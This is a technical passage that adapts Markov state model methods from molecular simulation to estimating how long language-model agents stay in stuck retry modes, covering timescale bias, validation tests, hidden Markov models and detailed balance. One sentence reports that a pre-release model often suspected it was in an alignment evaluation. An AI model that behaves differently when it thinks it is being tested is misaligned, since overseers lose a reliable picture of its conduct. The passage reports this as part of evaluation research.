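The timescale is still rising at a lag of 2,000 steps. By then the imbalance between the two modes has shrunk to less than 1% of its original size, so an estimate from a realistic amount of data would be mostly noise.

### Why sorting into states makes timescales too short

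The agent's slow pattern is $(1, 1, -4, -4)$ on plan, act, retry and excuse. The merged state contains four act steps for every retry step, so the pattern's average there is zero. The clusters keep only the values on plan and excuse, which carry half of the pattern's variance. At lags of more than a few steps, the estimated eigenvalue is therefore half the true one, $0.5 \times 0.9975^\tau$. Converting this to a timescale $\hat t$ gives

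$$\frac{1}{\hat t} = \frac{1}{t} + \frac{\ln 2}{\tau}$$

where $t$ is the true timescale. The clustering costs a factor of one half once per lag, however long the lag is, so a longer lag spreads the loss over more steps. This is why the error shrinks only in proportion to $1/\tau$.

Prinz, Wu and colleagues (2011) show in *Markov models of molecular kinetics* that, in general, if the clusters lose a share $\delta^2$ of the slow pattern's variance, then $1/\hat t$ exceeds $1/t$ by at most $-\ln(1-\delta^2)/\tau$. Even a loss of 1% can reduce a timescale of 400 steps to about 285 at a lag of 10. The loss is greatest where the pattern changes quickly, at the border between modes. In one of their examples, where a particle moves between two wells, they needed a lag of about 2,000 steps to get within 3% of the true timescale with one state per well, but only about 500 with six states, most of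 them near the border.

*Markov State Models from short non-Equilibrium Simulations* (2017) describes a way to measure this loss. The method estimates the true eigenvalues from transitions over two successive lags, without the error from clustering, and compares them with the model's eigenvalues. For the merged clustering, a simple ratio is enough. The estimated eigenvalue is 0.389 at a lag of 100 and 0.303 at a lag of 200. Both contain the same factor of one half, so dividing the second by the first cancels it and leaves 0.779, which gives the correct timescale of 400 steps.

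The model is certain to underestimate the timescales only if the process is reversible and the data are plentiful. If the process is irreversible, the model can also overestimate them. Suppose each of an agent's steps fails independently with probability 0.05, and the researcher sorts steps by whether any of the last 20 failed. The one-step transition matrix gives a timescale of about 12 steps, although the failures have no slow pattern. Scarce data can also lead to overestimates. In the roundtable of Zuckerman and colleagues, O'Connor and Huang report that if a neural network's slowest timescale is ten or more times that of a conventional model, the network has often overfitted.

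### The Chapman–Kolmogorov test

Prinz and colleagues point out that the eigenvectors, as well as the timescales, must stay the same as the lag changes. Suppose the matrix at one lag implies that the coding agent gets stuck with probability 0.0005 per step and recovers with probability 0.002, while the matrix at a longer lag implies the reverse. Both give an eigenvalue of 0.9975 per step, so the timescale is 400 steps at both lags and the plot of timescale against lag is flat. But the first matrix implies that the agent is stuck 20% of the time, and the second implies 80%.

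The *Chapman–Kolmogorov test* compares the probabilities themselves. It checks whether

$$\hat P(\tau)^k \approx \hat P(k\tau)$$

where both matrices come from the same data. The two sides can differ because each multiplication assumes that the process has settled into its usual distribution inside its current state. In another example from Prinz and colleagues, 5% of simulated particles have crossed from one well to the other after 250 steps. Many of them are still near the border and soon cross back. The true share in the second well after 500 steps is 8.8%, but a two-state model predicts 9.5%.

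The merged clustering of the coding agent fails by a much wider margin. The table shows the probability that an agent now in the excuse state is also there some time later.

| Steps later | In the data | Predicted from the matrix at lag 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41% | 41% |
| 200 | 34% | 22% |
| 500 | 21% | 11% |
| 2,000 | 10% | 10% |

Only the rows between the first and last test the model. The first row agrees because the researcher fitted the model at that lag. The last agrees because the agent has almost reached its long-run distribution by then, and even a bad model usually gets that distribution right.

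Prinz and colleagues recommend comparing a few probabilities of this kind, such as the chance of being in a given mode again, because single entries of a large matrix are too uncertain. They also advise testing all the times that the data cover, rather than only comparing $\tau$ with $2\tau$, because an error that is small after two lags can grow later. The differences have to be judged against the statistical uncertainty, and for agents a bootstrap over whole runs is a sensible way to estimate it.

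*03 msm estimation and validation*, a tutorial for the MSM software package PyEMMA, runs the test on metastable sets found with a version of PCCA. The number of sets is chosen from the gap between timescales, so a failed test can also mean that this number was a bad choice, as PyEMMA's *04* notes.

A model can pass both tests and still give wrong answers. In *Exploring the free energy gain of phase separation via Markov State Modeling*, Biedermann and Heuer (2018) simulated two kinds of particles separating on a small grid. They averaged the results of ten models, each built from its own set of 25,500 runs, to make statistical error negligible. The nine slowest timescales were nearly flat and the Chapman–Kolmogorov test showed excellent agreement, but the long-run probabilities differed significantly from those of an independent method. They think the likely cause is that few direct transitions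 connected the states. They had focused the test on the chances of staying in a state or moving to a neighbouring one, to avoid comparing very small numbers, though they report similar agreement for other transitions. In a study of agents, the chance of leaving a persistent mode is also very small.

### Held-out scores and outside checks

Scoring models on held-out data helps a researcher choose between them. McGibbon and Pande (2015), in *Variational cross-validation of slow dynamical modes in molecular kinetics*, proposed fitting the slow patterns on one part of the data and scoring them on the rest. In the roundtable, Mey, Nüske and Klus describe a closely related score that sums each pattern's correlation with itself one lag later. For a reversible process, no set of $m$ patterns can score higher than the sum of the $m$ largest true eigenvalues. On the fitting data, a flexible model can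 exceed this limit by finding patterns that lasted only by chance, but its score drops on new data because those patterns don't last as long there.

The score ranks models but doesn't show that the best one is good enough, since one model will score highest even if they all leave out the same important feature. *Optimized parameter selection reveals trends in Markov state models for protein folding* compares many models of twelve proteins and recommends cross-validation, but warns that precise predictions of speed depend on the chosen features.

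All these tests use data of the same kind as the fitting data. In the roundtable, Bowman uses implied timescales mainly to weed out really bad models, and regards comparison with laboratory experiments as the real test. Giangreco and Caflisch warn that if short runs haven't covered the possible states properly, the long-run distribution of a model built from them usually ends up close to that of the sample, so it mostly describes where the researcher started the runs. In earlier work, one of them and a colleague, Scalco, compared two ways of building a model from short protein simulations, checking both against one very long simulation in which the protein folded and unfolded many times. A few very long runs of an agent could provide the same kind of check.

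### Tests of Markov order

A more direct test is to check whether the previous state helps predict the next one when the present state is known. In a first-order chain it doesn't. A second-order chain has a separate set of probabilities for each pair of previous and present states.

In the merged clustering, the previous state helps predict the next one. The chance that the coding agent's next step is an excuse is about 0.1% if it came to the merged state from plan, because it is then almost certainly acting, and 40% if it came from excuse, because it is then almost certainly retrying.

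A second-order model always fits the existing data at least as well, because it has more free probabilities. The *Akaike information criterion* (AIC) charges for them. If $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the log-likelihoods of the two models and $k_1$ and $k_2$ their numbers of free probabilities, one computes

$$\Delta_{\text{AIC}} = -2(\ell_2 - \ell_1) + 2(k_2 - k_1)$$

and prefers the first-order model if the result is positive. Four states need 12 free probabilities in a first-order model and 48 in a second-order one, so the second-order model has to raise the log-likelihood by more than 36. With 100 states, it would have to raise it by 980,100, which few logs could achieve even if the agent had a strong memory. The test also looks only one step further back, so it can miss the effect of a long history of failures.

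### TraceToChain

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* combines an order test with a timing test in TraceToChain, a procedure for predicting how often a language-model agent will succeed within a given number of steps.

Ward clustering groups the steps into states using rule-based features such as the tool type and the retry flag. It starts with every step in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the variation within clusters. The procedure chooses the number of clusters using a score that compares each step's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. It then counts the transitions between states and adds one to every count, including zeros.

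The resulting chain has two states that the agent never leaves, success and failure. Let $Q$ contain the probabilities of moving between the other states, and $r$ the probability of going from each of them directly to success. For an agent that starts in state $s$, the probability of success within $d$ steps is entry $s$ of

$$(I - Q^d)(I - Q)^{-1} r$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. For example, with a single working state, a success chance of 0.1 per step and a failure chance of 0.05, the agent succeeds within 10 steps with probability 54% and eventually with probability 67%. Plotted against $d$, this probability gives the agent's *reliability curve*.

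TraceToChain accepts a chain only if it passes two fit tests. The first compares how long successful runs took with the chain's prediction, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The second uses the AIC to compare a first-order model with a second-order one.

Simulated data showed why both tests are necessary. On 30 sets of runs from a known first-order chain, the combined test accepted the model every time. On 15 sets from a second-order chain, the test of success times rejected none, while the AIC comparison rejected all 15, with values between −1,540 and −1,310. The test of success times can miss these failures because it reduces each run to a single number, and a model with the wrong paths can still reproduce the distribution of that number.

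The main experiment covered seven agent frameworks, including ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT. For each one, the researchers generated 400 runs, fitted a chain to half of them and tested it on the other half. The largest error in any reliability curve was 0.053, and every chain passed the test of success times. With 200 test runs, a success rate near one half has a standard error of about 0.035, so errors of this size could easily come from chance.

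However, the researchers simulated these runs instead of recording real agents. They generated them from Markov chains designed to resemble a published classification of agent failures, then added noise to the features. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a Markov chain when there is one, but it doesn't test whether real agents behave like one. The researchers left real trajectories from the benchmarks SWE-bench and τ-bench for later work because those trajectories lack suitable step-by-step features.

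The experiments also provide little evidence about persistent modes. In the seven chains that the study derives directly from the published classification, the largest eigenvalue of $Q$ is 0.656, which corresponds to a timescale of about 2.4 steps. The timing test uses only successful runs, so it excludes any run in which the agent stays in a retry loop until the step limit.

The study includes another check that suits agents well. If repeated attempts at a task are independent and all have success probability $R$, then all $k$ attempts succeed with probability $R^k$. A higher observed rate means that the chain treats groups of attempts as the same when they differ. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on half of the tasks and 10% of the time on the other half. Its average success rate is 50%, so the formula predicts that five attempts at a task will all succeed 3% of the time, but the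 true figure is 30%.

### Transitions in real runs

In *Taxi*, Dar (2026) tested the value of the previous state on real agents. Taxi is a system for analysing agent logs, built by Rival, the security company where Dar works. Four agents, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, examined the same 2,737 warnings about possible security flaws in code and decided which were genuine. This produced 10,515 runs with 87,140 steps. Dar used text patterns to sort the steps into 29 behaviours, based on the tool, the agent's stated purpose, what it was looking at and how it justified its verdict.

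On runs not used for fitting, knowing the current behaviour reduced the uncertainty about the next from about 4.2 to 3.3 bits, which is like going from 18 equally likely options to 10. Also knowing the behaviour before that reduced it by at most another 0.02 bits. At this level of detail, a first-order chain therefore predicts the next step about as well as the second-order model Dar compared it with.

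This is better evidence about agents than TraceToChain's simulations, but it is a brief result in the appendix of a company's report on its own product. There may also be too little data to detect memory. A second-order model of 29 behaviours has 23,548 free probabilities, and the data set contains only about 66,000 sequences of three steps. With so little data for each probability, the model may predict new runs poorly even if the earlier behaviour matters.

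The runs were also short, averaging about eight steps with a limit of 20. Dar found that runs reaching the limit had two to three times the usual share of searches for where a symbol is defined. Some of these agents may have been in a persistent mode, but the runs ended too early to tell.

### Why good one-step prediction is not enough

An agent leaves a persistent mode so rarely that a model can get the escape probability wrong with little effect on the average quality of its one-step predictions. The four-state agent leaves its stuck mode with probability 0.002 per step. A model that estimated this probability as 0.0005 would predict a mean escape time of 2,000 steps instead of 500, but its one-step predictions would be worse by only about 0.002 bits per stuck step. That is a tenth of the 0.02 bits that Dar treats as a small difference.

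A model can even have the right average chance of leaving and still be wrong about long episodes. Suppose 90% of stuck episodes last 100 steps on average and the other 10% last 4,100 on average, but the agent's steps look the same in both kinds. The overall average is still 500 steps, so the fitted matrix is almost the same as before. An order test finds almost nothing, because the kind of episode can't be inferred from the previous step. But the model predicts that 1.8% of episodes last more than 2,000 steps, and in fact 6.1% do.

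The Chapman–Kolmogorov idea can expose this mistake, but only if the runs are long enough. Suppose a tester picks random moments at which the agent is stuck and restarts it from there. After 50 steps, 92% of the runs have never left the stuck mode, while the model predicts 90%. A few hundred runs would be too few to detect that difference. After 500 steps, 73% have never left, while the model predicts 37%. Twenty runs of 500 steps would usually be enough to show that the model is wrong.

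## Where agents break the assumptions of the method

When a model of an agent fails the tests, the researcher has to find out why, because the fix depends on the cause. For example, a longer lag helps if the states leave out recent history, but not if the log mixes different kinds of task.

### States that forget

A state made up of the full transcript, the files and the running programs contains all the information that matters, but it never recurs. Zekri and colleagues show that until the context window is full, every new token makes the text longer, so a language model can't return to an earlier text. Even with a full window, the data cover almost none of the possible transitions, since GPT-3's training data had only $5 \times 10^{11}$ tokens. If each state occurs only once in a log, the estimated transition matrix gives probability 1 to whatever happened next, so the model can only reproduce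 the log.

Short labels do recur, but they omit information. In the bad clustering of the four-state coding agent, act and retry share one label (called *tool* from here on), which doesn't show whether the agent is working or stuck. The implied timescale is therefore shorter than the true 400 steps. Increasing the lag reduces this error only slowly, and the lag can't exceed the length of the runs.

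A researcher can instead include recent history in the state. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) does this for a text generator whose next token depends only on the last few tokens. The state is the list of those tokens, which gains the new token and loses the oldest at each step, so the states form an exact Markov chain. For an agent's labels, the chain is usually only approximate, because no fixed number of past labels contains everything relevant to predicting the next one. The table compares different kinds of history for the merged labels, at a lag of 100 steps and with unlimited data.

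| The state contains | Possible states | Implied timescale |
|---|---|---|
| the present label | 3 | 106 |
| the last two labels | 7 | 169 |
| the last five labels | 99 | 328 |
| the present label and the last one that wasn't *tool* | 4 | 400 |

Five labels are still not quite enough, because the agent sometimes makes five tool calls in a row. The last row does better with only four states (plan, tool after plan, tool after excuse, and excuse), since the last plan or excuse nearly always shows which mode the agent is in. Keeping only the piece of history that matters also limits the number of states. With the 29 behaviours that Dar used for real agents, lists of five would give 20.5 million possible states, while adding a count of consecutive failures, capped at 20, to the current behaviour would give 609 (29 × 21).

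*Learning from history* (2014) applies a similar idea to proteins, labelling each moment by which of two end states the molecule visited last. It compares travel times estimated from the full history with those estimated from a look-back of only 5% or 10% of the average travel time between the end states. For the four-state agent, the two escape times average 1,250 steps, so even a 5% look-back would be about 60 steps. A 50-step run is too short for that, unless the tester started it from a saved point and kept the earlier log.

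### Hidden Markov models

A *hidden Markov model* (HMM) keeps the short labels but assumes that an unseen state produces them. Two hidden states, one for each mode, are enough for the merged labels. The working mode produces plan and tool equally often, and the stuck mode produces tool and excuse equally often. A single tool call could come from either mode, but a stretch with twenty excuses and no plans almost certainly comes from the stuck mode. The transition matrix between the hidden modes has the right eigenvalue, 0.9975 per step, and therefore the right timescale.

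The usual fitting procedure is the Baum–Welch algorithm. It starts from a guess at the probabilities, calculates how likely each step is to belong to each hidden state, uses the results to re-estimate the probabilities, and repeats. Because different first guesses can lead to different answers, *Projected and Hidden Markov Models for calculating kinetics and metastable states* takes the first guess from PCCA+. In the example, PCCA+ gives the tool label a membership of 0.8 in the working mode. Tool calls make up 50% of all steps and the working mode makes up 80%, so the first guess for how often the working mode produces a tool call is $0.5 \times 0.8 / 0.8 = 0.5$, which is already correct.

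The same paper proves that an HMM with one hidden state per mode is exact, even for poor labels, if the full process meets four conditions. The process must be reversible, it must be in its long-run distribution, its modes must last much longer than any change inside them, and it must spend almost no time between modes. Agents may well violate the first two conditions. An HMM can still be useful then, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it is exact.

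The hidden states must also be memoryless, meaning that the chance of leaving one can't depend on how long the agent has been in it. If a retry loop gets harder to leave with every failure, a model with a single stuck state will predict too few very long episodes. Adding a second stuck state for episodes that have already lasted a while may help, but the researcher has to check this on new runs.

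HMMs already work as a description of real coding agents. In *AutoSpec*, Li and Wang (2026) asked eight agents to use the proof checker Lean to prove that 159 programs meet their specifications. They gave every tool call one of five labels (reading, writing, building, querying Lean's language server, or other) and fitted a single HMM with five hidden phases to all the agents' calls. One phase is mostly reading, while others combine reading with writing or queries, so the same label can belong to different kinds of work. Claude Opus 5.5 made 16% of its calls in the reading phase, and GLM 5.3 made 53%.

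Li and Wang use the phases to compare how the agents work. Seven of the eight agents were limited to 100 calls per program, and the eighth to 400, so a mode that lasts 500 steps would rarely have ended before the agent reached its limit.

### Probabilities that change during a run

A fixed transition matrix also requires the agent's transition probabilities to stay the same throughout a run. *The 4/$\delta$ Bound* (2025) makes this assumption for a language model that works with a program verifier. The pair must pass four stages, from writing the code to solving the logical constraints, to reach the final state "verified". If each attempt at a stage succeeds with the same probability $\delta$, a stage takes $1/\delta$ attempts on average and the whole job takes $4/\delta$, which is eight attempts when $\delta = 0.5$.

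The answer depends heavily on $\delta$ staying constant. Suppose the first attempt at a stage succeeds with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/3, the third with 1/4, and so on, perhaps because the failed attempts clutter the transcript. The chance of still being at the same stage after $n$ attempts is then

$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{2}{3} \times \dots \times \frac{n}{n+1} = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

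The fraction of agents that have not yet passed the stage shrinks so slowly with repeated attempts that the average number of attempts needed is infinite. Yet half of all agents pass at the first attempt, so a short test would show nothing unusual.

An agent's probabilities can drift during a run because its transcript grows, its task moves from reading code to editing and testing it, and the harness occasionally trims old messages. Suppose the four-state agent gets stuck with probability 0.0001 per step in the first 500 steps of a run and 0.0009 in the next 500. A single matrix fitted to many such runs gives about 0.0005 and predicts that the agent will be stuck 19% of the time in the long run. The figure would be 5% with the early probabilities and 31% with the late ones, and the late figure is the one that matters for longer runs.

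*Measuring the Unmeasurable* states the assumption and advises splitting the log into segments if its fit tests fail. A more direct check is to estimate one matrix from early steps and another from late steps, and compare them whether or not the tests fail. If they differ, the researcher can keep a separate matrix for each segment and predict a whole run by multiplying the matrices in sequence. For two segments of 500 steps each, the prediction is $P_1^{500} P_2^{500}$. Each matrix is then estimated from only part of the data, which reduces accuracy most for rare exits.

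Step number may be a poor way to divide the runs. If the transition probabilities actually depend on the length of the transcript, they can differ between two agents at step 400. The researcher could then add transcript length to the state, as short, medium or long. This turns four states into twelve, and one fixed matrix may be enough again. That matrix can also include the harness's trimming of the transcript, as a transition from long to short.

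### Groups that stay together while the task moves on

Sometimes an agent's activities change so much during a run that it doesn't stay in any set of states for long, yet different runs still follow separate courses. Suppose the agent starts 80 of 100 runs by reading the failing test and the other 20 by reading something else, and 200 steps later it is no longer reading in any of them.

| First steps | Editing later | Retrying later |
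|---|---|---|
| reads the failing test | 76 | 4 |
| reads something else | 2 | 18 |

The early and late labels have nothing in common, so the eigenvalues of this table are meaningless. But the runs that start by reading the test mostly stay together, and so do the others. Mathematicians call such groups *finite-time coherent sets*. Each pairs a set of states at the start of a time window with a set at the end, so that most runs that start in the first set finish in the second.

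Singular values measure how well the groups stay together. After correcting for group sizes, the second singular value of this table is 0.82. A value of 1 would mean that the first steps fully determine the later ones, and 0 that they have no influence. VAMP, the method of Wu and Noé, computes the same quantity for larger sets of features. In one example, they simulated a noisy process with two metastable states, and the signs of the second pair of singular functions clearly separated the two states.

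Coherent sets don't replace escape times, because they describe only one window of steps. A researcher can't extrapolate from steps 1–200 to step 2,000. The example also doesn't show that reading the test causes the better outcome, since the runs that read it may have had different tickets from the runs that didn't.

### Runs that end

Much of the theory refers to a long-run distribution, which is of little use for agents that finish their job and stop. Even for a language model that never stops, Zekri and colleagues' bound on how far it still is from its long-run distribution guarantees nothing until the model has generated two full context windows of text.

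For runs that end, the natural model is an absorbing chain like the one in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*. If $Q$ again covers moves between unfinished states, the entries of $(I - Q)^{-1}$ are the average numbers of visits to each state before the run ends. Suppose the four-state agent finishes its job with probability 0.01 at each act step. Starting from plan, it takes about 202 working steps and 50 stuck steps on average. Only about 9% of runs get stuck, but those that do lose an average of 500 steps each time.

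Long runs are not representative of all runs. After 1,000 steps, fewer than 4% of runs are still going, and 59% of those are stuck. Among runs that remain unfinished for even longer, the stuck share settles at 65%, its value in the quasi-stationary distribution of the whole unfinished process. An unfinished run at that point needs about 580 more steps on average to finish. A tester who examines only the runs that hit a high step limit will therefore greatly overestimate how often the agent is stuck. The appropriate distribution for studying the stuck mode itself is the quasi-stationary distribution of that mode alone, with both recovery and finishing counted as exits.

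Another option is to restart the agent whenever it reaches a chosen target, which creates a process with a long-run distribution. *Markov state models revisited* (2026) uses this to compute the mean time from a starting point $A$ to a target $B$:

$$m = \frac{\tau}{\pi_B} - \tau$$

where $\pi_B$ is the long-run share of time that the restarted process spends in $B$. If an agent takes 500 steps on average to get from the start of a retry loop back to planning, it is at the target for one step in every 501. With a lag of one step, the formula gives $501 - 1 = 500$.

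This estimate is correct even if the microstates omit relevant history, because a matrix estimated from a process in its long-run distribution has the right long-run shares whether or not the process is Markovian in those states. But the data must come from the restarted process after it has settled down, which loses some of the advantage of short runs. The result is also only a mean, which can hide a few very long episodes.

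### Mixing different tasks

A log that mixes tasks can produce a slow timescale even when the agent has no slow behaviour. Suppose an agent handles two equally common kinds of ticket. At each step, it consults the documentation with probability 0.1 on one kind and 0.9 on the other, regardless of what it did before, so no run ever changes mode.

Now pool the runs. The probability that the agent consults the documentation at a given step and again $\tau$ steps later is

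$$0.5 \times 0.1^2 + 0.5 \times 0.9^2 = 0.41$$

It consults the documentation at half of all steps, so the chance of doing so again is $0.41/0.5 = 0.82$. The pooled transition matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.82 & 0.18 \\ 0.18 & 0.82 \end{pmatrix}$$

and it is the same at every lag. Its second eigenvalue is 0.64, so the implied timescale is $-\tau/\ln 0.64 = 2.24\tau$. It is 2.24 steps at a lag of 1 and 224 steps at a lag of 100, and it never levels off.

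The Chapman–Kolmogorov test detects the problem. The matrix at lag $\tau$ predicts a 70% chance of consulting the documentation again after $2\tau$ steps, but the real chance is still 82%. A researcher could easily misread this failure, though. With 50-step runs, the timescale rises to about 110 steps by the longest usable lags, much as it would if bad clustering were hiding a real mode. An HMM is even more misleading, because it fits these data perfectly with two hidden states that never change into each other, and the two kinds of ticket then look like two permanent modes.

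The size of the effect depends on how much the label's probability differs between tasks. The eigenvalue is the variance of that probability across tasks divided by the total variance of the label, here $0.16/0.25$. With probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, the eigenvalue would be 0.04 and the timescale would be about a third of the lag.

A simple check is to shuffle the steps within each run and compute the timescale again. In this example the timescale stays the same, so it doesn't come from the order of the steps. If it came from a real mode that comes and goes within runs, it would mostly disappear. The check is inconclusive if each run stays in one mode throughout. The researcher then needs several runs of the same ticket, ideally from the same starting point. If some runs show one behaviour and some the other, the ticket alone can't explain the difference.

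When an agent works through a queue of tickets, its behaviour changes within a run whenever a new kind of ticket arrives. Shuffling should therefore stay within a single ticket, and the analyst should check whether apparent mode changes coincide with changes of ticket. Where tasks really differ, it is best to estimate a separate transition matrix for each kind and then combine the predictions.

Pooling can also make retries look more useful than they are. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves that hidden differences between tasks lower the chance of at least one success in repeated attempts. The agent with success rates of 90% on half of its tasks and 10% on the rest would have a 97% chance of at least one success in five tries if every task had the average rate of 50%. The true chance is 70%, because the agent often fails all five tries at a hard task.

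The same problem arises when a researcher pools different agents. Li and Wang fitted one HMM to all eight of their agents so that each phase would mean the same thing for each one. But after the reading phase, GPT-6 went on to drafting in 98% of cases, and Leanstral 1.5 in only 18%. The shared phases are useful for comparing agents, but estimating escape times would require separate transition probabilities for each agent.

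Test runs may not represent real use either. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a test in which, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

### Are language-model agents reversible?

Physicists call the condition for reversibility *detailed balance*. One can test it by multiplying the transition probabilities around a loop of states in each direction. For a reversible process, the two products are equal for every loop. In the four-state agent, the loop from plan to act, excuse, retry and back to plan has a product of $2.0 \times 10^{-7}$ in both directions. In the agent that cycles through plan, edit and test, the product is 0.98 in one direction and about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ in the other.

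*Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports approximate detailed balance in some simple agents, although one would expect agents to be irreversible because they may never undo actions such as deleting a file or finishing a job. In the paper's first task, the model receives a word whose letters add up to 100 (with A = 1, B = 2 and so on) and has to produce another such word. GPT-5 Nano produced 645 different words in 20,000 attempts. Among these words were 140 loops of three with transitions in both directions between each pair. The product of the transition probabilities going one way around a loop agreed with the product going the other way, within measurement error.

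Their second agent searches for a formula that fits a set of data, using several language models and longer reasoning. They recorded 50,228 transitions between 7,484 formulas. Under detailed balance, one can give each state $f$ a number $V(f)$, its *potential*, such that

$$\ln \frac{P(g \mid f)}{P(f \mid g)} = V(f) - V(g)$$

for every pair of states. Song and colleagues fitted these numbers and computed the correlation $r$ between the two sides.

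A fit of this kind produces some correlation even from meaningless data, so the researchers repeated it with the destinations of the transitions randomised, and then with simulated transitions that obey detailed balance exactly. They also built two control agents, in which a language model only predicts the next number in a random string and a program turns its answer into a new random string.

| Agent | Measured $r$ | Randomised | Detailed balance imposed |
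|---|---|---|---|
| Formula search | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Words adding up to 100 (GPT-5 Nano) | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Five-letter words starting with S (Qwen2.5) | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Random strings (Qwen2.5) | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Random strings (GPT-5 Nano) | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.86 |

Two further tasks gave 0.79 and 0.84, but from only 15 and 7 pairs of states. The formula search comes close to detailed balance, but the result for five-letter words is closer to the random controls than to the formula search, so Song and colleagues' description of the result as "a tendency" seems about right. They also conjecture that detailed balance is universal in language-model generation, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

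The conditions were also narrow. Each transition was a single generation, from one word or formula to the next. In the formula search, the researchers set the software to show the model one earlier formula at a time, chosen almost uniformly from those found so far. The experiment therefore measured which formulas the model proposes when shown a given one. A coding agent instead continues from where its own last step ended, with a growing transcript.

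The correlation for the formula search comes from 1,317 pairs of formulas with repeated transitions in both directions. Song and colleagues saw transitions in only one direction for another 18,935 pairs. Most of these pairs had only one observed transition, so the reverse transition may be rare, and the researchers found them broadly compatible with detailed balance. But a truly one-way step would be in this second group, where the test is weakest.

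Detailed balance can reveal little about whether an agent is stuck, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour in the word task shows. The model soon settled on ATTITUDE. From there its only valid moves were to PERSONAL, PROBLEM and DISCIPLINE, and it always went straight back from each. These moves form no loops of three or more states, so they satisfy detailed balance automatically. But 98% of the attempts from ATTITUDE failed, because the model repeated the word or gave one that broke the rule. The analysis covers only transitions between valid words, so it leaves out these failures, which are the behaviour most like a persistent mode in the whole study.

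Song and colleagues warn that detailed balance may not hold when the states involve a lot of tool use and interaction with an environment, as a coding agent's do. Their study is a good reason to run the loop test on an agent's own log, but not to assume reversibility in the estimate beforehand.

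## Estimating modes that are rarely entered or rarely left

Suppose a tester runs the four-state coding agent 200 times for 50 steps each, always starting in its working mode. About five of the runs enter the stuck mode, {retry, excuse}. Because they enter it partway through, the 200 runs contain only about 118 steps at which the agent is stuck and the tester can see what it does next. With an escape probability of 0.002 per step, the expected number of escapes is 0.24, and about four out of five such experiments contain no escapes.

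Seeing no escapes puts only a lower bound on the mean escape time. If the agent escapes with probability $p$ per step, the chance of seeing no escape in 118 steps is $(1-p)^{118}$, which is below 5% only if $p$ is above 0.025. The tester can therefore rule out a mean escape time of less than about 40 steps. The true mean is 500 steps, but a mean of 50,000 steps or a permanent trap would also fit the data.

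Standard ways of building the model don't help. The row-by-row estimate sets the escape probability to zero, so the modelled agent can never leave the stuck mode. In the roundtable of Zuckerman and colleagues, Giangreco and Caflisch prefer to drop poorly sampled regions and keep only the largest set of states that the runs connect in both directions. On short protein simulations, this brought the estimated travel times closer to those in a very long simulation. With the coding agent, this approach would delete retry and excuse, the two states that the tester most needs to know about.

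The tester can estimate the escape time much better by starting 200 runs in the stuck mode. These runs contain about 9,500 stuck steps and 19 escapes, enough to place the mean escape time between about 320 and 830 steps with 95% confidence. The tester would need about 16,000 runs starting in the working mode to see as many escapes.

### Why the starting points can be chosen

An MSM combines the two batches of runs. The first batch gives the entry rate, from about 5 entries in 9,900 working steps, and the second gives the escape rate. From these two rates, the MSM recovers the true long-run share of stuck steps, 20%, even though the agent was stuck for nearly half of the recorded steps.

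If the Markov property holds, the tester's choice of starting points doesn't distort these rates, because every visit to retry has the same chance of leading to plan, whether the agent got there by itself or the tester put it there. Extra starts in retry make the estimates for that state more precise without changing the values they converge to. The tester can look at the first results before choosing the next starting points, but discarding runs because of how they turned out would distort the estimates.

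The remaining uncertainty is mostly about the entry rate. Five entries are compatible with a rate from 0.00016 to 0.0012 per step, so even if the escape rate were known exactly, the long-run share of time stuck could be from 8% to 37%. More runs started inside the stuck mode would barely narrow this range.

### When the choice of starting points causes errors

The argument fails if a microstate contains situations with different futures. The bad clustering merges act and retry into one *tool* state, which in the long run contains four act steps for every retry step. If the tester starts half of the runs in each mode, the ratio is about one to one. The chance that an agent in the tool state is making an excuse 10 steps later should be 10%, but these runs give an estimate of 24%.

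For reversible processes, *Markov State Models from short non-Equilibrium Simulations* derives the size of this error. With unlimited runs, the estimated probability of moving from microstate $i$ to microstate $j$ is wrong by

$$\sum_{m \ge 2} \lambda_m(\tau)\; b_{jm}\, \left( \bar\psi_m^{\text{data}}(i) - \bar\psi_m^{\text{long run}}(i) \right)$$

Here $\lambda_m$ and $\psi_m$ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the full process, $\bar\psi_m(i)$ is the average of $\psi_m$ inside microstate $i$, and $b_{jm}$ is the sum of $\psi_m$ over microstate $j$, weighted by long-run probability. For the tool state, with the slow eigenvector scaled to $(0.5, 0.5, -2, -2)$, the average is about −0.71 in the data and 0 in the long run. The eigenvalue at a lag of 10 is 0.975 and $b$ for excuse is −0.2, so the error is 0.14.

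The error disappears if the slow eigenvectors are constant inside each microstate, which a good clustering achieves. It also shrinks at longer lags, but no faster than the slow process relaxes. At a lag of 40 steps, close to the limit for a 50-step run, the estimate for the tool state is still 23%. Some researchers have suggested preparing the starting points so that each microstate begins with its correct long-run mix. The formula shows that this removes the error only from the first transition of each run, because the mix changes as the runs proceed.

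Wan and Voelz (2019), in *Adaptive Markov State Model estimation using short reseeding trajectories*, show that the estimated relaxation time can be too long or too short. They simulated a particle that moves between two regions. When it started in the middle of a region, short lags gave too long an estimate because the particle needed time to reach the border. When it started at random points within the region, the estimate was too short. Similarly, a tester who starts every stuck run after twenty failures could overestimate the escape time, while one who includes many agents that have only just failed could underestimate it.

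Wan and Voelz also imitated the procedure for two small proteins by cutting short segments from very long simulations, with the same number starting in each microstate. One protein, the WW domain, is folded about 75% of the time. The row-by-row estimate and the standard reversible estimate both underestimated this share, because far more microstates were unfolded than folded. For an agent, starting the same number of runs in each microstate could make a mode look too common if the clustering divided it into many microstates.

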